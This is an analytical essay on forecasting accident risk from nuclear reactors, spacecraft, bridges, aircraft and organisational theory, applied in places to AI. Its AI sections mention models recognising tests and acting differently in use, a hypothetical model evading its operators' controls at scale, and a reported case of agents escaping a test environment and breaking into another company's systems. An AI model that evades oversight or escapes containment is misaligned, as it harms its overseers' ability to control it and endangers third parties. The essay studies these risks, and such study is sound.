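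Industry partly disagreed with critics of the Reactor Safety Study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high. But it agreed with the critics that the study understated the uncertainty, and found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

### Three Mile Island

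Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks of cooling water as a greater danger than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators, and a small leak caused this accident. The study had also predicted that the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity. But it did not analyze any sequence in which operators misread an instrument and switched off pumps they needed.

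Lewis and colleagues cite 659 reactor-years for water-cooled reactors in America and abroad. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 3% at the study's rate, and about 15% at the upper end of its error range, 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. One accident is therefore weak evidence against the estimate, though it fits a wider error range better. Robert Budnitz, a member of the review group, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies had turned out "more or less right".

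### Predicted and observed core damage

According to Sornette and colleagues, later assessments of individual plants usually put the risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and one new design in Finland was rated at 1 in 500,000. They compared these estimates with the record of three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or five damaged reactors, in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years.

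At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the middle of that range, the expected number of events in 12,500 reactor-years is 1.25. If events are independent, the chance of three or more is 13% and the chance of five or more is 0.9%. The estimates look worse for large releases of radioactivity, which the assessments rated about ten times rarer than core damage. The expected number is then 0.125, and the chance of two or more is 0.7%.

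The 0.9% is misleading because it depends on treating the three reactors that one tsunami wrecked at Fukushima as independent. If each had a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the chance that two particular neighbours of a damaged reactor would also suffer core damage in the same week would be about 4 in a trillion. The 13% is the fairer test of how often accidents start. But the assessments covered one reactor at a time, so they also left out how much damage a single event could do.

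The accident record has come to fit the assessments better since Fukushima. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20,600 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents in that time is 34%, and the chance of at least six, the number on the broader list of accidents at commercial reactors, is about 2%. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore hard to rule out for large modern plants. A rate of 1 in 100,000 for all the world's reactors is much harder to believe, since the chance of three or more accidents would then be about 1 in 800.

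Defenders reply that nobody claimed the assessments covered everything. The American Reactor Safety Study considered only failures that begin inside a plant running at full power, and its scope did not include Soviet designs such as Chernobyl's. Later assessments typically assumed a good safety culture and modelled only unintentional failures, and many left out other reactors on the site. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that specialists have long used such assessments to find weak points and compare designs, and that three to five events are too few for broad conclusions.

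The reply is fair to the engineers, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants the total risk. An assessment that leaves out tsunamis, sabotage and careless management gives only the risk from the remaining causes, so the total must be higher unless the other figures are overestimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, adds that the assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

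### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew differed much more widely. They ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management, according to *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* by Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986. At the managers' figure, he points out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

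NASA flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two, about one in every 68 flights. If the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%, compared with about 1 in a million at management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. The engineers were clearly closer, but Feynman reported their estimates after the Challenger accident, so hindsight may have raised some of them.

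Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA's risk analysts used three decades of flight experience to recalculate the danger of the early flights. They put the risk at about 1 in 10 on the first flights and about 1 in 90 on the last. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, the chance of 24 successful flights before Challenger would have been only 8%, so either NASA had been lucky or the new figure was somewhat too high. The analysts could include foam strikes and leaking booster seals because each had already destroyed a shuttle, evidence that was not available before the first flight.

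### Scoring near misses

Assessments can also use accidents that nearly happened, which the NRC calls precursors and has scored since 1979. An analyst takes the failures that occurred as given, then calculates the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.

Suppose the reactor with two cooling lines loses grid power, and one line doesn't start but the other keeps the core cool. If one failure in ten disables both lines, the surviving line had about a 12% chance of failing too, so the event scores 0.12. Eight such events add up to about one expected case of core damage, even if no core has been damaged. Dividing the total score by reactor-years gives a rough accident rate long before there are enough accidents to estimate it directly.

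The scores given to near misses still depend on the model. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. To calculate how close the fire came to melting the core, the Reactor Safety Study had to estimate the chance that certain valves would keep working as the fire went on. It assumed a mathematical curve and set its scale from a single observed failure time, which Lewis and colleagues criticised. A near miss may also get a low score, or none, if it points to a danger missing from the fault tree.

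### Risk limits for AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of harm from AI and that developers prove their risk is below it. Its examples are 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control and for biological weapons made with AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. It cites the American requirement that new reactor designs have a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 years. Under a similar rule in aviation, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

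Nuclear and aviation limits apply to a unit of exposure, such as a reactor-year or a flight hour, but the AI examples give no unit. If 1 in 100,000 were a yearly limit for each developer, ten developers could pose a combined risk of 0.2% over 20 years. If it were a limit for each new model, the total would depend on how many models they released.

Experience alone could not show that a developer met the limit. By the Rule of Three, that would take 300,000 trials without a loss of control, in conditions where one could have happened. Wasil and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of evidence, from tests of a model's behaviour to studies of its internal workings. But they also report signs that AI systems can sometimes recognise a test, and a model that does so might behave differently in use. A pump behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, so tests are a reasonable guide to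 how often it will fail in service.

Independence is also harder to establish for AI. A developer might use a second AI model to check the first, and estimate the chance that both fail by multiplying their separate chances of failure. If both are copies of one model, or learned from similar data, they may share a blind spot, and the second model could add as little protection as the third cooling line did.

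*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, describes a method in which assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to harm in society, place each path in a band of likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. The method does not need component failure rates, which nobody has for AI. The written record makes it easier for others to challenge the assumptions, which Lewis's group struggled to do with the Reactor Safety Study. The bands still rest largely on judgement, and the list of paths can be incomplete, as the study's list was for the accident at Three Mile Island.

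In their reports, AI developers have tended to describe risk in words rather than numbers. In its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, published in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible and gave no overall probability. This avoids the false precision of the Reactor Safety Study's summary, but it leaves no prediction that can later be compared with a count of accidents.

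## Accident investigations: failures nobody had foreseen

A fault tree includes only the failures that engineers thought of, so its accuracy depends partly on how often they overlook something important. Accident investigations are the best evidence of what they overlook. In each of six well-known cases between 1940 and 1988, designers relied on a belief that seemed reasonable but was false. In some cases nobody knew about the mechanism that caused the failure, while in others specialists in another field knew about it, or people in the same field knew and thought it didn't matter.

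### Mechanisms nobody knew about

In September 1944, operators at Hanford in Washington State started the B Reactor, the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. They had raised its power to about 9 megawatts, out of a planned 250, when the power began to fall, although nobody had changed anything. Within a day the chain reaction stopped. Some hours later operators could run the reactor again, but its power fell a second time.

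The physicist John Wheeler worked out the cause from the timing. Splitting uranium atoms produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more readily than any substance physicists had measured, and it left too few to keep the chain reaction going. It has a half-life of about nine hours, so enough of it decayed after the shutdown for the reactor to recover.

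Earlier reactors had given little warning because the effect depends on how intensely a reactor runs. After a day or two of steady operation, the loss of neutrons to xenon, as a share of the greatest possible loss, is

φ / (φ + φ*)

Here φ is the neutron flux, the number of neutrons that cross each square centimetre per second, and φ* is the flux at which a xenon atom is as likely to absorb a neutron as to decay. The loss is 1% of its maximum at a hundredth of φ*, 50% at φ* and 91% at ten times φ*.

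Hanford was a near miss rather than a failure because DuPont, which built the reactor, had added 504 fuel tubes to the 1,500 in the physicists' design as a margin against unforeseen problems. Loading uranium into the extra tubes offset the effect of the xenon, and the reactor reached full power early in 1945.

In 1954, the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Its designers expected lithium-6 to add to the explosion and lithium-7 to stay inert, and predicted a yield of 6 megatons. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fuel for nuclear fusion, and the yield was 15 megatons (Nielsen, 2026, *Which Future?*). The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and the number of deaths is still disputed. Later designers counted lithium-7 as fuel, and the United States enlarged the exclusion zone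 around its tests.

As far as the designers knew, both mechanisms were new, though the Hanford case is not clear-cut because Wheeler had already considered whether a fission product might absorb neutrons. He did not know which product would do so, or how strongly.

### Mechanisms known in other fields

American shipyards welded thousands of merchant ships during the Second World War, including the Liberty cargo ships, because welding was faster than riveting. They used steel of a quality that had served well in riveted ships. But some steel loses its toughness in the cold and can snap without stretching first, especially where a notch concentrates the stress. A crack in a riveted hull tends to stop at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is effectively one piece of metal, so a crack can run all the way around it. In January 1943 the new tanker Schenectady broke almost in two while moored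 in calm water.

A government board found fractures in 970 of 4,694 welded ships, or 21%, according to TWI, a welding research organisation, though few broke up. In 1946 the board blamed notches in steel that was sensitive to them at the ships' operating temperatures, and specifications that failed to screen out such steel. Poor workmanship contributed too, since half the fractures in one class of tanker began in welds away from any awkward design feature. Shipbuilders rounded off the corners of hatches, added riveted straps to stop cracks and eventually adopted tougher steel. The federal Ship Structure Committee later reported that further fractures gave no reason to change the board's conclusions.

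Some bridge engineers had already encountered the problem. A welded steel bridge at Hasselt in Belgium cracked and collapsed in 1938, about a year after it opened.

The Comet airliner failed through metal fatigue, in which repeated loading gradually cracks a part that could easily bear the same load once. The sociologist John Downer (2010) writes in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that engineers had been studying fatigue in machine parts since the 1840s. The Comet's maker, de Havilland, also knew about fatigue, and tested a section of the cabin by repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure inside. The section lasted about 18,000 simulated flights. The two Comets that broke up in early 1954 had made about 1,290 and 900.

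The fatigue test misled de Havilland because its engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to about twice its normal pressure to check its strength. This slightly stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, where stress was highest, and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal on aircraft in service. The first wreck fell into the sea, and investigators had not found the cause when the second aircraft broke up three months later. British government engineers then put a complete Comet fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure until it split near a window, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Later Comets had thicker skin and rounder windows. A forecaster could list fatigue as a possible cause of failure by drawing on another field, but the designers had already taken fatigue seriously and made their mistake in testing for it.

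### Mechanisms known and discounted

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 as the world's third-longest suspension bridge. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, treated wind as a steady force, and by that standard the bridge was strong enough. But it was unusually slender, with a deck only 1/72 as wide as the main span was long and stiffening girders 8 feet deep. The deck rose and fell in the wind from the day the bridge opened. On 7 November, in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, it began to twist, and about an hour later it collapsed.

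Engineers call this kind of twisting flutter. Each twist changes the flow of air around the deck, which adds energy to the next twist. An engineer timed 12 swings a minute on the day of the collapse. At that rate, if each swing were 5% larger than the last, the motion would double in a little over a minute. For decades, physics textbooks instead attributed the collapse to resonance, in which the wind pushes in time with the bridge's natural rhythm. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) traces how later authors rejected that explanation, because flutter keeps growing as the wind rises, while resonance peaks at one wind speed.

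According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the replacement bridge has trusses 33 feet deep, and the US government now requires wind-tunnel tests for bridges it funds.

Experts have disagreed about whether anyone should have foreseen the collapse. The federal board that investigated it concluded that engineers had not realised that wind forces known to wreck lighter, shorter bridges could affect one this large (findings reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine, 2022). The Bridge Forum's *Bridge Failure Database* likewise lists the cause as "Limited knowledge". But within months J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering, published a history of suspension bridges damaged by wind in the nineteenth century, and argued that the difficulties "had simply been forgotten". Moisseiff knew that two of his other bridges moved in the wind, though much less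 than this one, according to Live Science's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapses, forcing a complete rethink in structural engineering*.

Finch's argument is stronger. The board was lenient, and one of its three members, Othmar Ammann, had worked extensively with Moisseiff and belonged to the same small circle of designers. WSDOT also reports that leading bridge engineers think the bridge would have survived if it had been built to the state's original plan, with a truss 25 feet deep.

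The last case is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane and everyone else survived. Boeing had divided the metal skin into small panels with reinforcing straps, so that a tear would open one flap and let the air out safely. The design allowed for a crack 40 inches long, and engineers believed that no crack could grow from undetectable to that length between inspections.

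Boeing tested this belief by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. It also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, without major cracks. But the aircraft over Hawaii was 19 years old, flew in salty air and had poorly bonded metal sheets. Salt water seeped between the sheets, corroded them and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes and suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches.

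American accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme, but Aloha replied that it had complied with every federal requirement. Engineers knew that early 737s had bonding problems and that small cracks formed around rivets, but they did not consider the cracks a significant danger. The case therefore counts as a known problem that was discounted, though Downer argues that inspectors could have looked at those cracks without understanding what they meant.

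Afterwards, maintenance rules put more weight on how cracks grow. Downer wrote in 2010 that no similar incident had happened since. In 2011, the roof of a Southwest Airlines 737 tore open for about five feet along a row of cracked rivet holes, though nobody died.

### Downer's epistemic accidents

Downer calls Aloha 243 an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because an assumption about a technology proves false even though people had good reason to hold it. A single false assumption can cause such an accident, whereas a normal accident requires an unlucky combination of small faults.

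Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, explains why engineers cannot test such accidents out of existence:

1. A safety test has to reproduce every condition that could affect the result.
2. The list of conditions that might matter is potentially endless, while testers can control only a limited number.
3. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand which conditions matter, and they decide on the basis of existing theory.
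4. If the theory is wrong, the same error can affect both the design and the test.

Engineers based the flood defences at Fukushima on an estimate of the largest possible earthquake. Regulators used the same estimate to check the defences, so the check could not reveal that the estimate was wrong.

Downer expects epistemic accidents to be most common in new kinds of technology and to recur until somebody corrects the false belief behind them, as happened with the Comet. Each one therefore teaches engineers something. Downer thinks airliners became very safe because manufacturers kept to similar designs for decades, so lessons from old crashes still applied to new aircraft. An industry that changes its designs quickly loses this advantage.

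The argument shows that epistemic accidents must be possible, but not whether one new technology in ten has a fatal surprise or one in ten million. It also depends on judging which beliefs were reasonable, and people make that judgement after the disaster. Downer acknowledges that any example is contestable. Both Challenger and Fukushima can be disputed, and in Fukushima's case some scientists argue that by 2011 the plant's defences no longer matched the best knowledge of earthquakes.

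Someone who doesn't share the false belief behind a test can also sometimes discover the error. In the 1990s a biotechnology company altered a common soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. The initial safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon added the bacterium to living soil, the wheat growing in it died within two weeks. Downer uses the case to show how a standard test can mislead, and acknowledges that the lead researcher's warnings about worldwide damage went beyond the published evidence. But outsiders did catch the error before anyone released the organism.

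Engineers can also protect against problems they haven't identified. DuPont did not foresee the xenon problem, but its extra fuel tubes solved it. Margins like this make some epistemic accidents harmless, although nobody can know in advance how large a margin will be enough.

### What the reports leave out

These cases show that lists of failures for new technologies tend to be incomplete. The failure mechanisms involved nuclear physics, metallurgy and aerodynamics, and in several cases the designers had run tests. Forecasters therefore have a reason to raise any risk estimate built only from known failures.

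The cases do not show how much to add, because investigators write reports about bridges that fall, not about new designs that work as expected. If 200 comparable technologies were as new as these six, the surprise rate would be 3%. If there were only 12, it would be 50%. Authors also choose cases like these because they are famous, which makes surprises look more common than they are. On the other hand, a generous margin can absorb a mistake without anyone noticing, so some mistakes never enter the record.

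The welded ships are an exception, because the board also counted the ships that did not crack. It found that 21% fractured. But all the ships were exposed to the same mistake, so the whole fleet counts as a single case when estimating how often a new technology contains such a mistake.

Correct predictions can also be hard to find in the record. In 1946 physicists concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. Nielsen points out that they were right about this but wrong about lithium-7. Someone who read only accident reports would learn about the lithium-7 error but not the correct prediction about the atmosphere.

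Even a thorough investigation may leave the mechanism in doubt. The Tacoma board thought turbulent wind had probably caused the bridge's vertical motion and found no convincing evidence that aerodynamic instability was involved in that motion. WSDOT says experts still disagree about parts of the explanation. Engineers could fix the design anyway, because under every theory the deck was too light, narrow and flexible.

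### Tests at smaller scale

Smaller tests could have exposed some of these failures in advance, but only if they included the condition that mattered.

| Case | Evidence before the failure | Condition it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows | Calculations for steady wind | A flexible deck free to move in the wind |
| Welded ships | Good service in riveted ships | Notches and cold in a continuous welded hull |
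| Hanford B | Smaller reactors | High neutron flux for many hours |
| Castle Bravo | Calculations that treated lithium-7 as inert | A measurement of lithium-7 under energetic neutrons |
| Comet | Pressure tests on a cabin section | A section that engineers had not already overpressurised |
| Aloha 243 | 150,000 pressure cycles on half a fuselage | Poor bonding, salt and years of corrosion |

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the clearest case for small tests. After the bridge began to move, a team at the University of Washington built a 54-foot model of the whole bridge and an 8-foot model of one section. On 2 November 1940, five days before the collapse, the models showed that side winds could make the deck twist. The team recommended deflectors or holes in the girders, and expected the first deflectors to make the bridge safe within ten days. The models would probably have revealed the danger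 before construction if anyone had thought to build them then.

Brittle fracture was much harder to reproduce. Twelve years after the board's report, Mylonas, Drucker and Brunton (1958), in *Static Brittle-Fracture Initiation at Net Stress 40% of Yield*, reported the first controlled laboratory fractures of this kind in unwelded plate at average stresses well below the level at which steel normally starts to stretch permanently. Earlier tests under steady loads had generally failed to start such a fracture because undamaged steel stretched first. By contrast, physicists can test lithium-7 without a bomb by firing neutrons at a small sample and measuring how much tritium forms.

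The Comet and Aloha tests used full-size parts, so size was not their problem. Scale mattered most at Hanford. A small reactor can reveal xenon poisoning, and physicists near Chicago later confirmed the effect in one, but they had to run it at high power for many hours. At low flux or in a short run, even a careful experimenter would have seen almost no effect.

The same problem could affect AI if a system gains abilities as it grows. Suppose a model can evade its operators' controls only above a certain size, or only when it works for days or alongside many copies of itself. A smaller model would pass a short test whether or not the larger one was dangerous, so the result would hardly change a forecaster's estimate. Testing more small models would not help. A useful test would have to match the size, running time and access that the system will have in use, and such a test may itself be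 dangerous.

Developers can reduce that danger by increasing scale in steps, as Hanford's operators did when they found the xenon at 9 megawatts instead of 250. This helps only if trouble appears gradually, while the operators can still stop the system. The Hanford reactor lost power over several hours, which gave Wheeler time to work out why. At Bikini, the first sign of the error was an explosion two and a half times as large as predicted.

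## Organisational theory: normal accidents and its critics

Small faults in a machine can combine in ways that nobody planned for, so engineers can lose control of it even when they understand every part. The American sociologist Charles Perrow called this a normal accident, or system accident. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island, then developed his theory in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies will have such accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. If he is right, the accident rates of those technologies cannot fall to zero, and a forecaster needs to know which technologies these are and how low their rates can go.

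### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorts technologies by how their parts interact and how much slack is between them. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a failure at one step affects the next, and people can see it happen. In a complex system, parts that seem unrelated affect one another, perhaps because they share a pipe or a power supply, and operators have to infer what is happening from instruments. Chemical plants are complex partly because they use waste heat from one stage to warm another.

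Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts that can fail. If each affects only the next one in line, engineers have 999 pairs of failures to check. If any part can affect any other, there are 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion combinations of four.

A system is tightly coupled when its processes can't be delayed, its steps have a fixed order and there is only one way to do the job. A university is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. In a tightly coupled system, a failure can spread before anyone understands it.

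| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, welfare agencies |

Perrow expects normal accidents only where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. When a dam fails, the damage spreads quickly, but people can understand what broke. He calls this a component failure accident, and considers such accidents preventable and far more common than normal accidents. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry written soon after 2000, he explains that a normal accident may be quite rare, and is "normal" because the system's design makes it inescapable. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign such systems if an accident could kill hundreds of people.

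In his view, management can't easily solve the problem because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central control, since events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But in a complex system, operators on the spot need to make the decisions, since only they can work out what a strange combination of small faults means.

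### Three Mile Island

Perrow's leading case began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 and involved four failures:

1. A fault stopped the pumps in the secondary cooling circuit, which carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling water.
2. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left valves closed on their pipes, so no water got through.
3. The reactor's own water heated up and its pressure rose. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened, but the valve then stuck open and water kept escaping.
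4. A recently installed light in the control room indicated that the valve was shut. It showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close.

As the reactor lost water, steam formed inside it and pushed water into the tank whose level the operators were watching, which made the reactor look too full. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency pumps, which made things worse. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, and the operators closed a second valve on the leaking line. By then much of the core was badly damaged, and over half of it melted.

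According to Perrow, three of the four failures had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of them on its own. The designers had not realised that steam could make the instruments so misleading.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that Three Mile Island was an ordinary management failure. The strongest evidence for his view comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open in 1977 and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. A well-run industry would have known about the danger from this incident. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received a warning.

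Perrow accepts that people at the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He claims that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. We can't test that claim with Three Mile Island, because the accident happened at a plant where people did not try hard.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others began to study organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few accidents, including two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, power-grid managers and firefighting teams. They called these high-reliability organisations and concluded that their culture lets them escape Perrow's dilemma. Leaders set common goals and train everyone in them, so they can trust junior staff to act alone in an emergency. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises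 Weick's list of their common traits, which also includes redundancy, constant training (often in simulators) and limited learning by trial and error.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and two co-authors think these cases support Perrow rather than refute him (Dulac, Marais and Leveson 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). They point out that air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, when the researchers observed them, carriers can delay landings or divert aircraft. Both systems are therefore loosely coupled. They don't seem complex either, since La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that the staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

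Dulac and colleagues also object to Roberts's definition, which counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Most hazardous work could go wrong at any second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with a disaster every day could qualify. They would instead compare accident rates per unit of activity. By that measure, carrier landings are relatively dangerous.

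The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in 1993 against accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces. Computerised warning systems caused numerous near misses during the Cold War, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software accidents. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory wanting because training was often ineffective, and the organisations involved put their own interests ahead of safety and often did not learn from accidents.

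Sagan also argued that backups can cause accidents. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule radar base in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near the base so that its crew could check whether a loss of contact with the radar meant a Soviet attack. A nuclear explosion from the crash could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked like an attack.

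Sagan's cases are good evidence that small failures combine in the way Perrow described, but weaker evidence about how often such combinations end in disaster, since none led to a nuclear explosion or a war. A defender of high-reliability theory could count each near miss as a success.

### Which accidents count

Experts disagree about which accidents fit the theory. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of Perrow's book, described his warnings as "borne out perfectly" by Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Perrow does not count any of the four as a system accident, because designers, managers and workers made large, clearly avoidable mistakes. Banqiao does not count either, since dams are linear systems. The theory therefore leaves out the deadliest industrial disasters on record, and its leading case caused no immediate deaths.

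Perrow never gave a way to measure complexity or coupling. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) lists this among the standard criticisms, along with imprecise definitions. Hopkins has made similar complaints.

Frederick Wolf tried to supply the missing measurements using oil refineries. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reported that very few people had tested the theory. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf used the resources available to a refinery as a stand-in for coupling, presumably because spare staff and equipment provide slack, and found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (p = 0.01).

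"Validated" is too strong for this result. Refineries with more resources may also have better maintenance and training, so high-reliability theory would predict the same relationship. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Because every plant in the sample was a refinery, the study can't show whether complex, tightly coupled technologies have more accidents than other kinds.

Dulac and colleagues make a different criticism, that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and that safety devices can cause accidents. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, simplify a design or add slack to it. They can also limit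 the harm from an accident without foreseeing its cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

Perrow's position is closer to this than it first appears. He recommends redesign, and writes that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear or more loosely coupled. His claim is then that accidents are inevitable only while a design stays complex and tightly coupled. That is more plausible, but it makes the theory less useful for long-range forecasts, because designs change.

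### The Challenger launch

Organisations can also become more dangerous while their technology stays the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers openly documented the damage, but each time a shuttle returned safely, they and their managers became more confident that some erosion was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster until they accept the breach as normal.

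On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued on a conference call with NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the cold would stop the boosters' O-rings from sealing. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died.

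*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof had reversed by the time of the Challenger launch. NASA had once required engineers to show that a launch was safe, but under pressure from a slipping schedule, it required those who wanted to delay to show that it was unsafe. The 24 earlier shuttle flights had all returned, but by the Rule of Three this rules out only a risk above about one in eight per flight, and none of them had launched in such cold.

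Vaughan found that the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses Challenger and other disasters to argue that such events are not unforeseeable freak accidents, because people usually knew about the hazards and organisations failed to act on them. That fits Challenger and the Davis-Besse warning well, but it fits Castle Bravo badly, because nobody there knew that lithium-7 would add to the explosion.

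Some researchers use this kind of drift to reconcile Perrow with his rivals. As Williams and Yampolskiy explain, an organisation may begin with sound procedures and a strong safety culture, as high-reliability theory describes. Staff then find quicker ways to work and follow the written procedures less and less. This causes little trouble until an emergency forces everyone to coordinate closely again, and the organisation then has the kind of accident Perrow described. Scott Snook, who named this process practical drift, studied how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather.

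### Applying the theories to AI

AI systems appear to have both properties that worried Perrow. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Operators often can't tell why a neural network produced a particular output, and systems that trade shares or defend computer networks can act faster than people can intervene. Automatic monitors add parts that can fail, and operators may trust them too much. Maas also warns that it may be unclear what a near miss would look like, so developers might get few warnings.

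He makes an exception for uses in which people act slowly on a system's output. A biased program that advises judges on sentencing does harm, but officials have time to notice the errors. Coupling therefore depends on both the model and how people use it.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, classed the AI systems of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few of them connected one model to another, and expected the coupling to tighten. They also point out that a model that makes mistakes on the same share of tasks as a person, but works 100 times faster, makes 100 times as many mistakes an hour. One of their remedies is to loosen the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm an action.

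Some of their reassurances quickly became outdated. They wrote that AI systems could not yet independently take on tasks they were not designed for. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems.

Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's grid. One is availability. Far more people can run an AI model than can build a reactor, which spreads the possible points of failure around the world. The other is incompleteness, meaning that AI models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Both seem relevant, but nobody has measured either against accident rates.

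Williams and Yampolskiy point out that tools meant to explain an AI's behaviour can mislead, and they suggest that a false explanation can be worse than an alarm with no explanation. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and added to the confusion. Developers' safety tests mostly examine the model, but Kroll and colleagues note that a model that passes can still be part of a dangerous system if, for example, a hospital expects an overworked nurse to catch all its mistakes.

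Kroll and colleagues reject the question of risk "from AI" because, they argue, harm comes from whole systems of people and machines. This is a useful correction when the AI is a medical chatbot. But it assumes that AI will remain one component among many, which people who worry about goal-directed AI dispute.

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's ideas to the companies that build AI. They identify four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, and weakening independent oversight. They find signs of all four at the leading developers. For example, these companies write, apply and enforce the safety policies meant to constrain them.

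They admit that this evidence, which includes safety researchers' resignations and the companies' revisions of their policies, also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell learning from drifting standards, they propose checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. Nobody has yet done this systematically. The paper's historical cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster either, because all three are companies or agencies that had one.

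### A ranking without rates

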